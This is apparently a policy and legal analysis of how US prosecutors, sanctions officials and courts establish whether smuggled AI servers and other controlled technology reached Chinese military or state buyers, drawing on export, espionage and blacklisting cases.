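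Press accounts of the individual transactions do not name a ministry, a state laboratory or a military unit. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the 27 servers shipped to Kuala Lumpur went to a "China-based buyer". NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* refers to "buyers in China". The most specific account, *Chip Nvidia in Cina* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, traces 92 servers through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong to a company in Hangzhou that nobody has publicly identified. Hangzhou is home to both Alibaba and Hikvision, a camera maker whose largest shareholder is a state defence-electronics group, so the company's location alone does not show whether it has military or state ties.

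The reported payments do not identify a buyer either, because the two Malaysian shipping companies that paid Earthmade were presumably passing on someone else's money. For an order of 100 H100 servers, worth about $22 million, Lui allegedly gave the manufacturer papers for a sham customer run by a "Jackie Lui". According to TecnoAndroid, the FBI says Lui had bought a real person's identity documents three years earlier for use in such deals.

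Rozhavsky may have evidence that prosecutors don't need for the trial. The Hangzhou company may belong to the state, or Rozhavsky may have been using "the Chinese government" loosely for China. A conviction would not settle which is true, because none of the three charges depends on it. Even proof of a sale to the Chinese government would not prove a sale to its armed forces, since city governments and public hospitals are also government buyers. Investigators from the US Defense Department worked on the case, but they also investigate thefts and leaks of technology that the American military relies on, so their involvement is weak evidence of a military customer.

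### When the buyer's identity makes the sale illegal

The best proof of a military buyer comes from cases in which prosecutors had to establish who the customer was to win. This happens when a product needs no licence for an ordinary Chinese customer and the crime is selling it to a party on the Entity List.

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells the software and equipment that engineers use to design chips. Chinese companies could generally buy these tools without a licence, but the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university that later ordered the 474-node cluster, could not. The Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List in February 2015 over its work on supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university until 2021 under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to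 conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

In May 2015, three months after the university was listed, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed colleagues telling them to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The email shows that both names referred to the same customer and that the sales staff knew why this mattered. An investigator with only the English invoices would have seen the name of a design centre that was not on any list.

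In 2019 the Commerce Department added the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University" to the entry after finding that the university was also using that name and unlisted addresses to buy goods. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology", so the university had left the revealing part of its name untranslated. Before then, a seller who searched the list for that name would have found no match.

Shuren Qin, who lived in Massachusetts and owned a marine equipment company in China, was a procurement agent for Northwestern Polytechnical University. The university, which reported buying two H200s in October 2026, has been on the Entity List since 2001. Between 2015 and 2016 Qin exported 60 American hydrophones (underwater microphones) worth about $100,000 without a licence. Prosecutors said he had been taking requests for anti-submarine equipment from bodies affiliated with the PLA. He pleaded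 guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

Qin's case rested on his dealings with the university itself and on the false end-user information he caused the manufacturer and the US government to receive. In his plea, he admitted the allegation about the buyer. The hydrophones in his case cost less than half as much as one H100 server, but the public evidence of a defence-linked buyer is far stronger than it is for the $300 million of servers in the Lui case.

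The case of Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer who taught part-time at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more mixed. Shih wanted a type of high-power chip used in radar, missile guidance and electronic warfare, as well as in some commercial equipment. His associate Kiet Mai posed as an American customer so that an American manufacturer would make the chips. Shih paid with money from Chinese companies, routed through a company he controlled in Los Angeles, and the chips went to Chengdu GaStone Technology, a Chinese firm he had headed.

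The evidence of a military link in Shih's case came mainly from a government notice. When the Commerce Department put Chengdu GaStone on the Entity List in 2014, it said the company had been involved in illicit procurement for unauthorised military end use in China. Bank records showed who paid, and the notice explained why that mattered. But a listing requires only reasonable cause, and the notice did not show what happened to Shih's chips.

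A jury convicted Shih in 2019. The trial judge set aside the export convictions, and an appeals court restored them in 2023. The appeal was about whether the chips' power and frequency ratings brought them under the control, which the court could decide without establishing a military user. Shih's case therefore resembles the AI-chip cases more closely than Qin's does, even though its evidence of a military connection is stronger.

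Qin and the Cadence sales staff dealt with the university directly, so its name or alias was in their correspondence. Hsu dealt with intermediaries, so even if they were buying for a military institute, he may never have received a message that mentioned it.

### The law on agents of a foreign government

American law has a separate crime for people who secretly work for another state. Section 951 of Title 18 forbids anyone to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. The longest sentence is ten years. The statute defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate in the country under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. (The better-known Foreign Agents Registration Act mainly covers lobbying and publicity, and foreign companies can be principals under it.)

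The statute exempts people engaged in a "legal commercial transaction", but a smuggler could not claim that exemption. It can therefore apply to a procurement agent who takes orders from a military institute, and prosecutors have used it this way. Alexander Fishenko ran Arc Electronics, a Houston company that sent about $50 million of microelectronics to Russia, some of it for military and intelligence agencies. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to export offences and to acting as an unregistered agent of the Russian government. He was sentenced to ten years in prison.

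One of the government's exhibits was a letter from an electronics laboratory of the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence service. The laboratory identified itself as the user when it complained that microchips obtained through Arc were faulty and demanded replacements. A Chinese laboratory with a broken H100 might write a similar letter to its dealer in Shenzhen, where American investigators would be much less likely to find it.

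None of the reported charges in the six AI-chip cases uses section 951. The main obstacle to using it is the requirement of direction or control. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), a case about lobbying for Turkey, a federal appeals court held that a person does not become an agent merely by acting in parallel with a foreign government's interests or sharing its goals. Selling servers to a state laboratory does not by itself make a company the laboratory's agent. Prosecutors would need to show that an official gave orders and that the defendant agreed to follow them.

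As far as the public evidence shows, the instructions that reached Texas and Virginia in the Houston case came through private traders, even if a state body was the final customer. Prosecutors also have little to gain from using section 951, because the export offence carries twice the maximum sentence and requires no proof of a link to a government.

### Failures to prove benefit to a state

Economic espionage cases show how judges test a claimed link to a foreign state. The crime is stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". A company can be an instrumentality if a government substantially owns or controls it. Economic espionage law would not normally cover a procurement agent, who buys servers rather than stealing secrets, but proving the link to a foreign state is much the same problem.

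The US government probably lost the Fujian Jinhua case because it did not prove theft, although officials and commentators often cite the case as a failure to prove the role of the Chinese state. In 2018, prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, of conspiring to steal designs from the American company Micron. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. Her written order is one page long and gives no reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024), but Bloomberg reported that she concluded prosecutors had not proved the company took Micron's data. The Daily Journal describes Fujian Jinhua as state-owned, so a benefit to the company could count as a benefit to an instrumentality of the Chinese state.

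State ownership does not guarantee a conviction elsewhere either. On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a state-owned steelmaker, and three subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the department dropped the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again.

In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, of economic espionage for selling Pangang companies a DuPont process for making white pigment. The evidence included Liew's own written account of a 1991 meeting at which a senior Chinese official praised him and gave him directions. Soon afterwards he received a list of projects the state wanted, including the pigment process. Because the meeting took place years before the sales, the jury could infer that Liew knew from the start that he was helping the Chinese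 state.

The evidence linking Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to a foreign state dates from after his thefts began. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the thefts began when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. The later dates come from Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* and from the Justice Department.

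| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to spring 2023 | Copied 1,255 Google documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account |
| From September 2023 | Looked for ways to work with Chinese state bodies, and applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the documents to a personal laptop |

Ding had committed the theft by April 2023, but the evidence of a link to the state dated only from September. At a hearing in the summer of 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent at the time of the theft from what he did later. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned since 2022 to build up his own company by working with state bodies, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a separate theft. One of Ding's lawyers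 said a few sentences at trial would have fixed the problem.

Ding argued before trial that he could not have committed economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the thefts. Chhabria ruled that the statute does not require state sponsorship, Courthouse News reported, so prosecutors needed to prove only what Ding intended or knew. In August 2026 Chhabria nevertheless acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts, calling it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

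The poor execution of the theft may also have counted. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Atkins (2026), *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) take the ruling as a sign that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a government. That makes sense, since a muddled theft looks more like the work of someone hoping to start a business than of someone carrying out a plan for a state.

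The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that "a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China". This is right as a starting point, although a state-controlled company can be an exception. The article also says that prosecutors failed to prove Ding was working for China, but the statute requires them to prove less than that.

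Evidence that a military user received the hardware does not prove that the agent meant to supply one when placing the order. Suppose an agent buys 100 servers for a dealer in Shenzhen in March and learns from a message in June that a missile institute has them. The purchase breaks the destination control in March, but the June message proves only who the user was. To prove that the agent meant to supply the institute, investigators would need an earlier message, a payment from the institute or a specification that only a weapons designer would write.

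### Does military-civil fusion make every Chinese buyer a military risk?

Some American officials think it matters little whether a purchase can be tied to a particular military user, because China's policy of military-civil fusion turns civilian technology to military use. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in 2019 that if a technology reaches China and officials there think it useful to the military, the military will get it. Supporters of this view also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

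According to purchase records, the PLA already buys AI systems and GPU time from civilian firms, which gives some support to the argument that hardware sold to these firms can serve the military. Chinese law also allows resale, so an American prosecutor who proves that a server reached a civilian buyer in Shenzhen has not shown that it will stay with that buyer.

The objection to this view is that it presumes a military link instead of proving one. A Chinese hospital that bought two servers could never show that it was not a military risk, because its nationality would be the evidence. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made a related point in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), writing that American officials often described the strategy as an accomplished fact when China was still struggling to carry it out. The Justice Department's China Initiative, the campaign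 against Chinese economic espionage that produced the Fujian Jinhua indictment, drew criticism, according to the Daily Journal, for sweeping up people who had done nothing wrong. The department ended it in 2022.

The same purchase records also count against the strong version of the argument, that the PLA can take whatever it wants from civilian companies. If it could, a Cyberspace Force unit would not have needed to advertise for four A100 servers, and the Jiangnan Institute would not have had to repeat its failed tenders. The US government does not act on the strong version either. In 2026 it approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies provided the chips were not for military users, a condition that would be pointless if nobody in China could keep civilian and military use apart.

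A weaker version of the argument, based on quantities, is more persuasive. At the price of Lui's 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070. If one in fifty ended up with a military unit, that would be about 21 servers, or 170 accelerators, three times as many as the PLA sought in the three requests with stated uses described earlier. A government could reasonably decide that this risk justifies requiring a licence for every server, even if the rest went to civilians. But on those figures, a prosecutor who told a jury that a particular server had gone to the military would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

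Military-civil fusion is therefore a good reason to control exports by destination, but it is poor evidence of who a defendant was working for. These uses are easy to confuse when officials announce an arrest. Essayli's statement on Lui refers to keeping technology from strengthening "our adversaries' military capabilities", which describes the purpose of the law and is not an allegation that Lui's servers strengthened them.

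The Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under a law passed by Congress. A company can qualify by contributing to military-civil fusion, even if it does not belong to the armed forces. The department must give reasons for a listing, but it does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In August 2026 a federal appeals court partly overturned the department's earlier win against a drone-maker on the list because there was no publicly stated rationale for the decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

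## What evidence supports a sanctions designation or a trade blacklisting?

The US government can restrict a company without charging it with a crime by adding it to a list. This takes much less evidence than a criminal conviction, and the restrictions usually begin within days. Three lists matter for AI hardware. The Treasury's sanctions list freezes assets, the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly restricts who can do business with the US government.

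### Three lists and their tests

The Treasury's list has the harshest effects. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes any property a listed party has in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with that party. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Takes Further Action on Russia's Attempts to Evade U.S. Sanctions* (2025) explains that the ban covers both providing goods or services to the party and receiving them from it.

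A company on the Entity List can still hold dollars and sell to Americans. According to BIS, the licence requirement for controlled goods applies whenever a listed party takes part in the deal, so the seller needs a licence if the agent is listed, even if the final customer is not.

The Pentagon's list, often called the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 law that created it, is not comparable to the Treasury's, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). It does not freeze assets or block chip exports. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, one of the companies that the United States approved to buy H200s. Alibaba has sued to be taken off the list, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

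| | Treasury sanctions list | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Freezes property and bars Americans from dealing with the party | Requires a licence for controlled exports | Bars Defense Department contracts and some federal funding |
| Test | A ground in a presidential order, such as having "acted for or on behalf of" a listed party | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the party threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Ties to named Chinese military or state bodies, or a contribution to military-civil fusion |
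| Who decides | OFAC, or the State Department under some orders | A committee of four or five departments | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| What is published | Identifying details, the legal ground and usually a press release | Names, addresses, licence policy and a short reason | Names and a short justification |
| How to challenge it | Petition OFAC or sue | Petition the committee; courts have little power to review the decision | Write to the department or sue |

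Designating an agent for having "acted for or on behalf of" someone requires a link to a party already under sanctions. Other grounds are easier to meet. In a Russia notice, OFAC (2024) designated a financial institution for "operating or having operated" in the country's defence and financial sectors. The State Department used the same ground against companies in third countries in October 2024, according to *OFAC new measures targeting third country enablers* (2024). An agent who sells servers into a named sector of the Russian economy can therefore face sanctions regardless of who uses the servers.

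Officials can add a party to the Entity List without finding a past violation, because the test also covers parties that "pose a significant risk" of becoming involved in harmful activities (Thompson Hine, 2025). A committee of the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, votes on each name. It adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote (BIS, 2025), so any voting department can block a removal.

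All three lists can rest on classified evidence. A company that sues over a Treasury or Pentagon listing can get the unclassified part of the record, and the judge can read the rest in private. Export decisions are much harder to challenge because in 2018 Congress exempted them from the statute companies normally use to sue government agencies. A company on the Entity List is largely limited to petitioning for removal and making constitutional arguments, so most court rulings on the quality of the evidence concern the Pentagon's list.

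Even when a court reviews a listing, it decides only whether "substantial evidence" supports the officials' decision, not whether they were right. Substantial evidence means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The court would therefore have to uphold a listing even if two reasonable people could read the same file and disagree, whereas the same disagreement among jurors would prevent a criminal conviction.

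### Designations over AI hardware

#### Sophgo

In October 2024 a Canadian research firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

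The Commerce Department put Sophgo and related companies on the Entity List in January 2025. BIS said they were "acting at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips. The formal reason, quoted by Thompson Hine, was that the technology would allow China to produce advanced chips "for military end-use".

Neither statement mentions Huawei or the chip from the accelerator, or identifies the official in Beijing who made the request or a military unit that would use the result. The public evidence that Sophgo's order ended up with Huawei is stronger than the evidence for either official reason, although it doesn't show whether Sophgo knew. Officials did not have to prove that it knew, because a company can be a diversion risk unintentionally.

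#### The Inspur subsidiaries

Inspur is one of China's largest server makers, and some PLA units have asked for its machines with Nvidia accelerators inside. The Commerce Department added the parent company, Inspur Group, to its trade blacklist on 2 March 2023. Executives of AMD and Nvidia then faced questions about their dealings with it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). But the listing did not automatically cover Inspur Group's subsidiaries. The department added six of them, including one in Taiwan, in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

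The Federal Register (2025) gives the most specific reason for listing among these Entity List cases because it identifies the conduct, the product and the purpose. It lists the subsidiaries for contributing to Inspur's development of supercomputers "for military end use", particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for projects for the Chinese government or military.

The committee did not name a supercomputer, a purchase, a date or a military customer. Its wording covers attempted as well as completed purchases, and civilian government projects as well as military ones. A subsidiary that tried and failed to buy American processors for a ministry's computer would fit part of the description. The committee may have much better evidence than it published, but outsiders can't check.

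#### Shreya Life Sciences

On 30 October 2024 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned 275 people and companies in 17 jurisdictions for supplying Russia (*Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers*, 2024). One was Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Treasury said it sanctioned Shreya because the company had made hundreds of shipments to Russia since 2023, worth tens of millions of dollars in total, including "advanced servers designed for artificial intelligence and machine learning" (*OFAC FAQ 1198*, 2024). OFAC issued a licence alongside the sanctions to protect trade in medicines.

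This is better evidence than the reasons published for Sophgo or Inspur, because it describes transactions that a third party can look for in trade data. Bloomberg had already done so, reporting days earlier that Shreya had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024 for about $300 million, or about $270,000 each. That is close to the price of the H100 servers in the Greg Lui case, so the count and the total look consistent. The Treasury's figure of "tens of millions" is much lower. The Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could document from its own sources.

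The Treasury did not identify a military user of the servers in its explanation. It didn't need to, because the Russia order covers whole sectors of the economy.

#### Buying for Iran's drone makers

The best examples of designations involving a clear military customer come from sanctions on Iran, though the goods are drone parts, not AI accelerators. In February 2025 OFAC designated six companies in Hong Kong and mainland China for obtaining drone components on behalf of an Iranian firm, Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra, and its subsidiary. The Treasury described both Iranian firms as key suppliers to Iran's drone and missile programmes.

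Here the Treasury named the customer, the goods and the link to weapons. The Iranian firm's activities were the evidence of a military purpose, so OFAC only had to connect the six suppliers to that firm. This approach is seldom possible in Chinese AI hardware cases, because the known recipients are traders and logistics companies with many possible customers.

#### Megaspeed

The United States added the Singapore importer Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, to its Entity List in November 2026, a week after officials described their investigation of the company without announcing charges. Listing a company without charging it could be reasonable, because a listing requires less proof than a prosecution. Investigators who can't show what happened to particular GPUs, or what an executive knew, may still have specific facts that point to a risk of diversion.

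### How courts have tested the Pentagon's list

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won the first important case in March 2021. The Pentagon had listed it under Section 1237, an older law that also let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies (DLA Piper, 2026). The listing would have forced Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi invested in 5G and AI, and that its founder had won a state award for entrepreneurs, which about 500 other business leaders had also won. A judge in Washington blocked the listing, and the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi two months later.

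Congress had by then passed Section 1260H, and in December 2024 it broadened that section's test. A company now qualifies if it is "affiliated with" the PLA or certain state bodies, and the statute defines affiliation as being "in close formal or informal association". Congress also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists.

The resulting justifications are short, and the June 2026 list covers 188 companies. For WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, the whole explanation was that it was "indirectly owned" by the state body that supervises government companies and "indirectly affiliated" with the PLA and the defence industry regulator. WuXi makes no AI hardware, but its lawsuit best shows what such a justification can rest on, because the judge examined the internal report. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James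 Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that each of the three claims rested on a misreading.

The ownership claim rested on a web post about an investment fund run by a state aviation company. Pentagon analysts mistook the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi, 5.32 per cent, for the share of WuXi that the fund owned. WuXi calculated that a 5.32 per cent stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's actual holding at about $200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the company.

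The two affiliation claims rested on a Chinese ministry's table of approved drug trials. The analysts wrote that WuXi had received approval to run studies with universities under the defence regulator and with a PLA hospital, but the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". Other companies had applied for the approvals, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The table also named the University of Michigan as the applicant for a trial at a hospital belonging to one of the same universities. Boasberg observed that, by the Pentagon's logic, the University of Michigan would be a Chinese military company.

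The judge blocked WuXi AppTec's listing on 7 August 2026, under a standard that courts call extremely deferential to the government. The Pentagon removed the company in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the judge had left room for the department to designate the company again if it described its evidence accurately.

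A week after the WuXi ruling, an appeals court decided the case of the drone maker DJI. It accepted one of the Pentagon's findings, that DJI knowingly received state assistance through a body linked to military planning, based on a single news article. The article reported that the body had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said that it had never received anything through the programme. Garcia (2026) wrote for the court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was using benefits available to it.

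Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. In the public version of its report, officials had blacked out all of that section except the heading. The lower court had upheld the finding by piecing together arguments from elsewhere in the file. The appeals court ruled that judges may not supply reasons for an agency, and sent the question back. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it. DJI stays on the list meanwhile. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the company's June 2026 listing also has new grounds that this case does not decide.

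Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won a broader ruling on 18 August. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same judge wrote that the Pentagon must tell a company it intends to list it, hand over the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the decision is final. The company has this right because the listing damages its reputation and shuts it out of government contracts. DJI had lost a similar argument four days earlier because its lawyers relied on lost business and did not press the argument that the listing shut it out of government contracts.

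The government objected that a company with advance notice could spin off assets or hide its ownership. The court was unconvinced in Hesai's case because the company is publicly traded and was already on the list, so a second warning gave it little new reason to hide anything. One of Hesai's lawyers told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that the Pentagon had removed Hesai from the list and put it back on new grounds hours later.

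The government's worry is much more reasonable for a procurement agent's shell company, which could move its stock and bank balance in a day. The ruling may not help such a company much. It concerns only the Pentagon's list, though Hesai's lawyer expects it to affect other lists. American courts also generally deny constitutional rights to foreign companies with no presence or property in the United States.

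None of these courts decided whether a company worked for the Chinese military. Xiaomi and WuXi won because the published or internal reasoning was poor, and Hesai won because nobody had asked for its side. These rulings are good evidence that a Pentagon listing can rest on careless work. They don't show how often this happens, since the companies that sue probably have the best cases.

### China's objections

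China's foreign ministry criticised the Pentagon's list the day after it appeared in June 2026. *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing* (Chu, 2026), in Global Times, reports the complaint that Washington lists companies first and looks for evidence later. The complaint has some merit for the Pentagon's list. In court, the department defended listing companies without showing them the evidence, and WuXi saw the report behind its listing only after it had sued.

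The complaint is less convincing when applied to the American lists in general. The Treasury described Shreya's shipments when it announced the sanctions, and press reporting supports the main points of that description. Chinese officials also object to the policy itself, which they regard as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. Better evidence would not answer that objection.

### European and British practice

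The European Union and the United Kingdom have listed Chinese and Hong Kong companies mainly for supplying Russia. Neither publishes an equivalent of the Pentagon's list or blacklists companies for sending Nvidia hardware to China.

EU governments must agree unanimously on sanctions, and they publish a statement of reasons for each party they list. If a listed party sues, the EU's courts check whether at least one reason has a "sufficiently solid factual basis", a test from the *Kadi* judgment of 2013. The governments must provide the evidence, which is often press articles and company web pages because member states are reluctant to share intelligence. The EU also names companies that support Russia's military industry in an annex to its trade rules, which has effects closer to those of the Entity List than to those of sanctions.

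In Britain, a minister can sanction someone if there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that they are involved in a prohibited activity, a lower standard than the American "reasonable cause to believe". A listed party first asks the minister to reverse the decision and can then go to the High Court, where judges tend to defer to the government on foreign policy. On paper, an EU listing is the easiest of these to overturn for lack of evidence, and an Entity List entry is the hardest.

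### Companies half-owned by listed parties

Agents often buy through companies that no government has listed. The Treasury has long treated a company as blocked if listed parties own half or more of it. The Entity List traditionally covered only the parties it named, so a separate, unlisted subsidiary was free to buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. The rule was meant to stop restricted parties operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Listed parties' stakes are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent by two listed companies are enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

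The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose a listed institute owns 50 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B. A is covered, so B is covered too, even though the institute's share of B's profits is only 25 per cent. An exporter that knows a listed party owns some of its customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. When the truce was extended in 2026, the bureau extended the suspension too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the text remains in the regulations and the bureau can restore it without further notice. Unless something changes, the rule returns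 on 10 January 2027. The United States suspended a measure against hidden buyers in exchange for minerals, which suggests that the government considers it useful but not indispensable.

Even if it were in force, the rule would miss some of the companies in this trade. It is based on ownership, not control, so it would not cover a company in which a listed party holds 49 per cent and appoints the whole board. Inspur Group owns only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information, the publicly traded company that makes its servers, so officials would probably still have had to name that subsidiary individually. American companies are exempt whoever owns them. In the Houston case, the Hong Kong customer Fortune Global and its apparent Shenzhen parent had no common owner on paper.

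EU and British asset freezes cover companies that a sanctioned party controls as well as those it owns. This catches more disguised companies, but control is harder to prove than a shareholding, and sellers have to judge it without an investigator's powers.

### New names after listing

Some listed companies have formed affiliates to trade without using the listed name, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). After its parent was listed in 2023, Inspur's server company took the English name IEIT Systems, and the group's American business became Aivres. A new name does not prove evasion, because a company whose suppliers have become nervous has an ordinary commercial reason to drop the brand. The renamed company also keeps the same shareholders and tax numbers.

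When the Treasury announced its February 2025 designations, it said that Iran kept looking for new front companies and foreign suppliers. A front company may own nothing except a bank account and a registered address, so its owners lose little by abandoning it.

An agent can register a Hong Kong company within days, but officials take much longer to list one. Two years passed between the listing of Inspur Group and that of its six subsidiaries, even though these were large, publicly known businesses. Even if the committee took only a few weeks over each name, a network that replaced its purchasing company after every few orders would still be buying through companies not yet listed.

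In June 2024 the Commerce Department added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, each shared by many companies that had diverted goods or might do so. Any company using one of those addresses now faces the licence requirement, whatever its name or registration date. The requirement also affects honest tenants, and a network can avoid it by paying for an address somewhere else.
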